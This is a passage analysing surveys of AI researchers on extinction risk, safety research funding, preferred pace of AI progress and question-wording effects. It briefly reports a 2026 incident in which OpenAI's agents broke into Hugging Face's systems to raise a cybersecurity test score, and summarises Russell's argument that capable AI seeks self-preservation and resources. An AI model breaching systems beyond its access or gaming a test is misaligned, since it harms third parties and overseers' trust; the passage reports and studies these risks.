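Journalists made similar mistakes with the 2023 round, in which the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives 5% as the mean, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls it an "average estimate". Both understate the mean by a factor of about three. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes that January's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.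 Readers of such a headline would assume that researchers roughly agree on 5%.

The word "extinction" is a problem in nearly all of these versions. Nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment, which AI Impacts lists among the survey's limitations. Several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, which is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. A summary that mentions only extinction may therefore lead readers to imagine different causes from the ones respondents had in mind.

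The paper on the 2023 round also contains a slip. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but in their abstract they write "at least a 10% chance". The abstract must be right, because the median answer to the control question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered more than 10%. Many people answer exactly 10%, so the share who answered more than 10% could be much smaller.

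### The same questions in 2016, 2023 and 2024

The 2024 figures in this table come from Portfolio. The last row combines the three direct questions.

| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome (extremely bad) | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| Five-outcome (extremely bad) | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Five-outcome (extremely bad) | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
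| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three direct questions | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

On the five-outcome question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then returned to 9% in 2023. With this many answers, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the means on the direct questions hardly moved over the same period, so they don't suggest that researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

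The 2023 answers are also less consistent with each other than the 2022 answers. Human extinction is an extremely bad outcome, and permanent disempowerment presumably is too, so respondents should have assigned at least about as much probability to the worst of the five outcomes as to the events in the direct questions. In 2022 the means were close, at 14% for the worst outcome and 15.7% for the general question. In 2023 they were 9% and 16.2%, even though both figures come from the same pool of respondents. Grace and colleagues suggest that most people who put probability on an "extremely bad" outcome had something on the scale of extinction in mind. They reason that the answers to all these questions are close, which is true of the medians but not of the 2023 means.

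In 2023, almost two-thirds of respondents put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so most were neither optimists who saw no danger nor pessimists who saw no benefit. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

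In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but concern seems to have grown only a little. The mean answer to that question rose by about two percentage points. When the three direct questions are combined, the mean rose from 16.6% in 2023 (weighted by the number of answers) to 18.2% in 2024, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%. The median jumped because that share passed one half.

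Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents in 2024 put the risk at 25% or more. The matching figure in the paper on the 2023 round appears to be one in ten, but it comes from the five-outcome question, which drew fewer high estimates, so the difference is not evidence that the share of respondents this worried more than doubled.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, considers the spread of answers more important than the median. He notes that a quarter of the answers from December 2024 were at or below 1% and another quarter were at or above 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The disagreement is wide, but most respondents do seem to agree that the risk is not zero. If the 25th percentile is 1%, then about three-quarters of them gave at least a 1% chance to extinction or disempowerment.

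### Other polls on catastrophe

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any ESPAI round. That survey defined HLMI differently, so it is hard to know whether opinion dipped in 2019 or the different wording led to lower answers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the general question from a very different group, the audience at a Harvard event in 2026. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. The audience was self-selected, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number. Still, the gap between 5% and about 50% is a good reason to check who was asked before comparing any two such figures.

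The most useful comparison is with the NLP Community Metasurvey, which polled a neighbouring group of researchers at almost the same time, in the summer of 2022. They work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them whether they agreed with a series of statements. One statement was that it is "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

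Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and Michael's team told them to choose a side even if they only leaned slightly towards it, so the 36% includes people who only weakly agreed. Respondents could also call the question ill-posed, say that they knew too little, or decline to answer. The two shares add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude these responses.

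The result comes from 327 researchers, about 5% of those who qualified by having at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Michael's team advertised on a mailing list, on Twitter, in Slack channels and at a conference, and also wrote personally to 568 senior authors, whereas AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually. People in the United States were overrepresented: they made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association.

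At first sight, the NLP researchers seem less worried than the ESPAI respondents. Only 36% of them called a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war plausible, even though such a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive and so should be easier to believe in than extinction. Three-quarters of the ESPAI respondents gave some probability to an extremely bad outcome.

But "plausible" has no agreed probability. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% might agree with the statement because 3% is far too high for a catastrophe, or disagree because a 3% chance is very unlikely. If most people call something plausible only when they give it about a 10% chance, the nearest ESPAI figure is the 41% who gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, which is not much higher than the 36% who agreed with the NLP statement. The NLP statement is also narrower in that it covers only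 catastrophes caused by AI systems' decisions, so a respondent who mainly feared people using AI to build weapons could reasonably disagree with it.

Michael and colleagues found the same mixture of hope and worry as AI Impacts. Large majorities of the NLP researchers thought their field had been good for the world and would continue to be. These majorities seem to have included some of the researchers who considered a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible.

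## Do researchers think too little is done to reduce the risk?

Most AI researchers want more safety research. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 69% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did then, up from 49% in 2016. The share was 70% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024.

| Round | Answers | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more | More or much more |
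|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | – | – | – | – | – | 70% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 72% |

The two rounded shares for 2022 add up to 68%, which is the figure that Grace and colleagues use.

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who answered "more" stayed at 35%, while the share who answered "much more" rose 19 percentage points and the share who answered "about the same" fell 18. Many people probably moved up one step. The combined share for "more" and "much more" rose 20 points, which is too large to be chance even with so few answers, but the changes since 2022 are small enough to be noise.

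Support for safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, although the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved. In 2023 that date came more than a decade closer, but support barely changed. The belief that HLMI is near therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason respondents want more safety research. Publicity about chatbots can't explain the earlier rise either, because the 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

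### What "more" leaves open

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that mainly aims to minimise the potential risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Its four examples were making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified), and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

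Two respondents could both answer "much more" when one wants proofs about the software in self-driving cars and the other wants a study of international treaties. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about bias in AI, and it made no difference to the results. Perhaps respondents already understood the term broadly or didn't read the examples closely.

"More" could also mean 5% more or ten times as much. AI Impacts did not tell respondents how much safety research there was, so each had to guess. Suppose safety research makes up 3% of all AI research. Someone who believes the share is 1% and wants it to be 3% will answer "more", even though the actual share is already what they want. Someone who believes it is 10% and wants 5% will answer "less", even though 5% is more than the actual share.

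Respondents also didn't have to say which other research should shrink to make room for more safety research, which would have been a stricter question. AAAI, which runs one of the ESPAI conferences, came closer to this in a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report. It found that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Respondents had to choose between two goals, but many had little to lose by their choice. According to The Decoder, 67% came from academia, where fewer people depend on the race to AGI for their living. About three-quarters of respondents also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to lead to AGI.

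Rounds are also hard to compare because "currently" referred to a different year in each. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2024, people who answered "more" in 2024 were asking for a higher level than people who gave that answer in 2016. The steady 70% since 2022 could therefore hide a change in researchers' views. A large expansion of safety research could also lower the share answering "more" without anyone changing their view of the right amount.

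In 2022, respondents who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by about six to one. Wrong guesses about how much is done now could produce such a lopsided result only if a great many people guessed too low. But "underinvestment" normally means that the benefits of spending more would exceed the costs, and AI Impacts did not ask anyone to weigh the two.

It also asked about "society", without specifying who should do the work or pay for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds, usually with a chance to see the group's earlier answers. The 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If ESPAI respondents agree, many may want companies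 to do more or governments to require more, without necessarily wanting a larger share of academic grants.

### Counting the actual effort

To check respondents' impressions, someone would have to measure how much safety research there is. The obvious things to count are papers, people and money, which can give very different estimates of safety's share of AI research.

Counting papers is the easiest method, but the AI Impacts definition depends on a paper's main aim, which the authors may not state. Three researchers might study the inner workings of a language model, one to make it safer, one to make it better and one out of curiosity, and their papers could look much the same. A count also misses research that companies don't publish. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and this may be true of their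 safety work too.

A headcount can include unpublished work, but it depends on job descriptions. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may count as a safety researcher in one tally and as a product developer in another.

Safety's share of AI research would probably be smaller if measured by spending than by number of researchers, because so much spending on AI goes to computing. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, and spend $1 billion on researchers and $9 billion on chips and data centres. If the safety team costs $50 million and uses another $50 million of computing, it makes up 5% of the researchers but 1% of the budget. A respondent who knew only the first figure might well answer differently from one who knew only the second.

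Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Jon Benton, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". His accusation is better informed than a typical survey answer, because people inside the companies can see more of what is done to reduce the risk than most respondents can. But it is no more specific about the amount than the survey answer "much more".

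### Russell's argument

AI Impacts also asked about a specific safety problem, as summarized by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that highly advanced AI is dangerous because it can make good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. Human values are very hard to specify, so the objective we give a system may leave out something we care about. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

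According to the summary, a system that optimises a function of *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. Russell describes the result as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose that a factory can produce 100 − 10*y* units a day, where *y* is the cleanliness of the river next to it, from 0 (dead) to 1 (clean). A system that has to maximise only output will choose *y* = 0 and produce ten more units than it would with a clean river. The owner might have preferred the clean river to the extra units, but the objective did not include the river.

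Respondents then answered three questions about the problem. The table shows the 2022 results, with the five answer options for each question combined into three groups.

| Question | Two lowest answers | Middle answer | Two highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an important problem? | 18% (not real or not important) | 24% (moderately important) | 58% (very important or among the most important in the field) |
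| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | 40% (less or much less) | 33% (as valuable) | 27% (more or much more) |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | 14% (easier or much easier) | 29% (as hard) | 57% (harder or much harder) |

There is a tension between how important respondents consider the problem and how much they value work on it. At least 31% must have rated the problem very important or higher without rating work on it as more valuable than other work. The tension need not involve the 40% who considered work on it less valuable, since nearly all of them could be among the 42% who called the problem moderately important at most.

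These people may be consistent, because answering the importance question does not require ranking problems. A researcher who thinks AI has ten very important problems, including this one, could naturally answer "as valuable as other problems".

The value of working on a problem also depends on how much progress the work is likely to bring. If a problem is twice as important as another, but a year of work on it achieves a third as much, that year is worth only two-thirds as much as a year spent on the other. Many respondents may have reasoned roughly like this, since 57% thought Russell's problem harder than others. Difficulty could also be a reason to do more work now, because a hard problem may need an early start.

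Another possible explanation is the word "today", since someone who expects to wait decades for HLMI may prefer to leave the problem until researchers have more advanced systems to study. If this were the main reason, work on the problem should have seemed considerably more valuable in 2023, when respondents expected HLMI much sooner. But Grace and colleagues found much the same pattern in both years. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important and 57% thought it harder than others, but respondents still did not generally consider work on it more valuable. The share who ranked it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%. Timing is therefore probably only part of the explanation, at most.

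A researcher can also want much more safety research without ranking it above other work. For example, someone who thinks that safety gets 1% of AI research and should get 3% wants to triple it, but would still leave 97% for other topics.

Russell's problem is only one part of what AI Impacts called safety research, and other risks seem to worry respondents more. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. The shares were 46% and 43% for two scenarios close to Russell's, in which powerful AI has the wrong goals.

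Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio's account of what appears to be the same survey. The others may still take that risk seriously, but the result makes it unlikely that the 72% who want more safety research are mostly thinking of extinction. Many of them may want work on deepfakes, misuse or inequality at least as much.

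### Faster or slower?

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits, so a question about pace involves a trade-off that the safety question lacks. In 2023 AI Impacts began asking respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

In that year, 39% chose faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", compared with 30% who chose "somewhat slower" and 16% who chose "much faster". In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The total share who wanted slower progress had not grown, but the share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% of all respondents.

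If 72% of respondents wanted more safety research and only 34% wanted slower progress, at least 38% wanted more safety research but not slower progress, assuming similar groups answered the two questions. Many researchers apparently believe safety work can catch up without a slowdown. Others may think a slowdown would do more harm than good, for instance by delaying medical advances.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. The figures match an online survey that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents thought that frontier development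 should slow down and 15.7% supported a temporary suspension, a total of 54.9%. That total does not necessarily include anyone who wanted a permanent stop.

| Preferred pace | ESPAI, October 2023 | ESPAI, December 2024 | Cybernews, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 39% | 34% | at most 19.6% |
| Current | 27% | 29% | 25.5% |
| Slower | 35% | 34% | 39.2% |
| Temporary suspension | not an option | not an option | 15.7% |

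Only 103 people took part in the Cybernews survey. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 54.9% would be about ten points either way, so the true share could be below half. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. AI Impacts, by contrast, invites only researchers who have published in one of six leading venues. About 44% of the Cybernews respondents were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America.

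The sample does not seem to have been unusually alarmed, though. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. That is close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 who gave at least that chance to a more extreme outcome, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. They differed from the ESPAI respondents more on what to do than on how great the danger is.

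The wording could explain some of the difference. Cybernews asked about frontier systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher might want to slow development of the largest models without slowing work on medical imaging. Cybernews asked what should happen to the pace of development, while AI Impacts asked which pace would make respondents feel most optimistic. People who saw a suspension among the answer options may also have seen slowing down as the moderate choice.

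Events in the 22 months between the two surveys probably mattered as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training and the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow improvements in frontier AI whenever safeguards can't keep up. Business Standard reports that he had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023 because that year's models were not capable enough to act as coherent agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. Someone who shares his reasoning could have chosen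 the current speed in December 2024 and a slowdown in October 2026 without changing their general attitude to risk.

Some of the companies' own researchers went further than their chief executives. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", compared a future intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios. The ESPAI probably under-represents researchers at these companies, but only people who agree with a petition sign it, so we can't tell from it how common Gao's view is among his colleagues.

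Gao argued that developers must coordinate to slow down, and AI Impacts' question assumes that they do. A researcher may want the whole world to slow down but oppose a slowdown at one company or in one country, because competitors would overtake it. The 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024 therefore probably include people who would oppose a slowdown that their rivals had not joined.

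## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

The 2023 forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 came from a question about when machines could do every task. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. No other wording change in the ESPAI moves a date this far, and the gap has appeared in all four rounds.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
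|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because respondents now expect both events sooner. They expected FAOL to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in the 2016 survey and about four times as far away in the 2024 survey.

Answers to the two questions also changed differently between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date hardly moved, while the FAOL date moved later by 28 years. Anyone who followed only the FAOL question would have concluded that researchers were becoming more sceptical. Both dates have since moved earlier, and Grace and colleagues found that the FAOL date's 48-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

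### Every task or every occupation

The two definitions set the same standard and allow the same exemptions, but AI Impacts introduced the questions differently.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | "every task" | every occupation |
| Instruction beforehand | assume that science continues without major negative disruption | none |
| Questions beforehand | none about particular occupations | dates for four occupations, then for one of the last occupations to become automatable |
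| 10% chance, 2023 | 2027 | 2037 |

Suppose an accountant's job consists of checking records, preparing tax returns, explaining the results to clients and deciding what to look into next. If a machine can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than a person, it can do the accountant's job. If all occupations consist of tasks in this way, FAOL arrives no later than HLMI, so FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

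FAOL could even come before HLMI, because people might still outdo machines at some task that no occupation depends on. The definitions also slightly support this order, since HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, while FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do every job. The survey answers are therefore in the wrong order, with FAOL 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey.

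"Every task" would seem to include everything workers do, even things that may not look like tasks, such as an experienced nurse noticing that a routine case has stopped being routine, or a manager taking responsibility for a project over several years. One could still deny that a job is just a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

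### What could explain the gap?

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions or from what respondents read just before them. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, while the forecast for FAOL did not reach 10% until 2037. For disruption alone to account for this difference, it would have to cut the probability for 2037 by at least half, so respondents would need to think a major disruption to science by then was about as likely as not. AI Impacts did not ask them about this, but it would be a remarkably gloomy view.

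Respondents' other answers fit poorly with another possible explanation, that they thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years and to fold laundry within ten. Neither estimate suggests that manual work would delay full automation until 2116.

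The occupations that respondents expected to be among the last to become automatable also count against this explanation. The five most common categories were:

| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

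No manual trade made the top five, although surgeons, who work with their hands, count as healthcare practitioners.

The same list helps test whether respondents doubted that machines could replace people in jobs where customers want a human. Both definitions exclude such advantages, but the word "occupation" may bring a priest or a judge to mind more readily than "task". If this doubt were the main reason for the late date, we might expect many respondents to name clergy, judges or social workers. They more often named computing and science, where a human presence matters less. The evidence is weak, though, because people may want human doctors and artists, and because AI Impacts had just asked these respondents about AI researchers, which could have made them think of computing.

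The order of the questions is harder to dismiss. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. FAOL can't arrive before the hardest occupation becomes automatable, and these respondents had just thought about a very hard one. "Every task" in the HLMI question also includes the hardest tasks, but someone who reads it quickly may think mainly of typical ones. For example, a respondent who expects AI to handle most office work in 20 years and to run a large company in 90 might answer 20 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL.

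Finally, some respondents may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that companies had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues thought this possible after testing the questions on volunteers. Adoption could easily take decades longer than invention, so even a minority who misread the question would make the aggregate date later.

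The published answers don't show whether the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts comes from question order, a misreading about adoption, or a sincere belief that jobs are more than their tasks, because all FAOL respondents read the same definition after the same occupations. AI Impacts could find out more by asking a random half of its respondents the FAOL question without the occupations first, and another random half the HLMI question after them.

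The cause affects which date to believe. If question order is responsible, the FAOL date may be the better forecast, since those respondents had considered the difficult cases. If respondents were thinking of adoption, the HLMI date is closer to what AI Impacts wanted to know. Averaging the two, as Adamczewski does, is reasonable when the cause is unknown, but the average is hard to interpret if the two groups were forecasting different events.

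### Years or probabilities

The answer format also makes a large difference. In principle, a respondent's answers describe the same curve whether the question gives years and asks for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) or gives probabilities and asks for years (the fixed-probabilities framing).

A hypothetical researcher, R, thinks HLMI will probably take a few decades but might come much sooner. When asked how many years it will take for HLMI to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, R answers 5, 20 and 50. When asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, R answers 15%, 30% and 50%. Both sets of answers are near the typical ones in 2023, and R would probably see nothing wrong with either. Gamma curves of the kind AI Impacts uses fit both sets almost exactly, but the first curve reaches 50% at about 20 years and the second at about 40.

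| Years from now | Curve if R names years | Curve if R names probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 24% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |
| 50 | 88% | 58% |

R's 50% date is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. If every respondent thought like R and half were asked in each format, the combined forecast would reach 50% after about 27 years, which R would not have answered in either format.

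In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, respondents who named years for given probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who named probabilities for given years put the 50% point 34 years away. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have announced 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047. Respondents who named probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

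Nobody has shown why asking for years and asking for probabilities produce different answers. One plausible reason is that people asked for years must name one by which HLMI will be 90% likely, even if they doubt it will ever arrive, while people asked for probabilities can give 50% for the last year on the list without saying when HLMI would become more likely. The years on the list may also influence people by suggesting that 40 years is a long time.

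Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This compromise doesn't correct for the effect of framing, since the truth need not lie in the middle, but the rounds can still be compared because each used the same mixture. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. It can't have caused that fall, however, because even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

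Differences in question format can skew comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, not for probabilities by given years, so their date of 2040 is probably earlier than a survey with both formats would have found.

### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent mostly in September and October 2019 to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Its main forecast, based on 289 replies, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. This appears to fit with the first two ESPAI rounds, which gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022.

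But in this survey HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The ESPAI definition requires machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply as well as better. If respondents took these differences into account, they should have given an earlier date than they would have for the ESPAI's HLMI.

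They did not, and there are at least two possible reasons. Researchers may have become more pessimistic about progress between 2016 and 2019, which would have cancelled out the effect of the easier definition. Or they may have paid little attention to the details and answered a general question about human-level AI.

Zhang and colleagues also collected evidence that helps a little with this problem. They recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the old, stricter definition, and could match 49 replies to the earlier answers. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, which suggests some growing pessimism, but with only 49 people the shift was not statistically significant. The group's 2019 date was also 16 years later than that of the new respondents, as we would expect if the stricter definition mattered.

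The method of combining answers had changed too. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve and drew one curve from those medians, whereas the earlier method averaged everyone's curves. When they applied the new method to the 2016 answers, the date was 2058 instead of 2061. They therefore compare 2060 with 2058 and conclude that opinion was stable. Comparing 2060 with the published 2061 would suggest that the date had moved a year earlier, although it had moved two years later when the same method was used for both surveys.

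The survey's 2% median for an extremely bad outcome has similar problems.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2019 | Median, ESPAI 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% |

The outcome categories were almost identical to the ESPAI's, but respondents were judging the effects of different machines. Systems that beat everyone at everything could reasonably be considered more dangerous than systems that beat the median worker at nine tasks out of ten, which leave people some work that they do better. The 373 answers also came from both new respondents, who read the new definition, and recontacted ones, who read the old. Treating 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022 as a trend assumes that the differences in definition did not affect the answers.

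### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording on estimates of catastrophe appears in a survey of the public. For a report published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

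| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median answer fell from about 5% to less than the chance of a baby becoming president. It seems unlikely that people had a stable opinion and merely expressed it in two ways.

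The institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, which makes the result harder to interpret. People might find it easier to express tiny probabilities as odds. Or the examples might have served as anchors, numbers that pull people's answers towards them even when they have little to do with the question. A person who has just read about lightning and presidents may assume that the answer should be in the millions, just as an empty percentage box may lead people to enter a whole number between 1 and 99. A better experiment would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples, and would also test a list of common events.

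Researchers in the ESPAI typed percentages and saw no such examples. If the effect were as large for them, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 12 million, which few people would treat as a reason to change policy.

AI Impacts doubts that this happened. It argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1 rather than 5. It also points to the many respondents who answered 10% or more. If "5%" means a minuscule chance, it isn't clear what "50%" means, and it would be odd if many respondents believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was around 5%.

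These arguments make sense, but the public survey weakens the one about whole numbers. The graduates could also have typed 0 or 1, and their median for extinction was still 5%. Yet people from the same sample answered 1 in 15 million when the format changed. So someone can type 5% without having a firm view that rules out much smaller numbers.

If reflection led people to the tiny estimates, respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought should give lower probabilities than the rest. AI Impacts reports that their answers were similar or somewhat higher. This is not conclusive, because people who already worry about AI probably spend more time thinking about it, but it suggests that the researchers were not just reacting to being asked for a percentage.

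An employee of the institute made a similar point, in a personal capacity, in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the institute's report. The employee thought the format had probably affected the experts in the institute's forecasting tournament less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the topics. That seems likely, but the effect on the experts could still be large. Even if it were a thousand times smaller than the effect in the public survey, it would still divide an estimate by several hundred.

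AI Impacts also rightly notes that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that odds may be no more reliable than percentages. The experiment shows that a person's answer can depend more on the answer format than on anything they believe about AI. It doesn't show that the public really believes the risk is 1 in 30 million, or that the risk is that low. Nobody can say how far the effect applies to AI researchers until someone repeats the experiment with them.

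### Forecasting the panel's opinion

In November 2025, a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) showed how the meaning of a result can change between the questionnaire and the report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do basic research tasks and about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

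The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for actual progress. On average, the panellists answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The report then stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote doesn't think that it has a 23% chance of winning the election. To see how the numbers come apart, take a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Her best prediction of the share is

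0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

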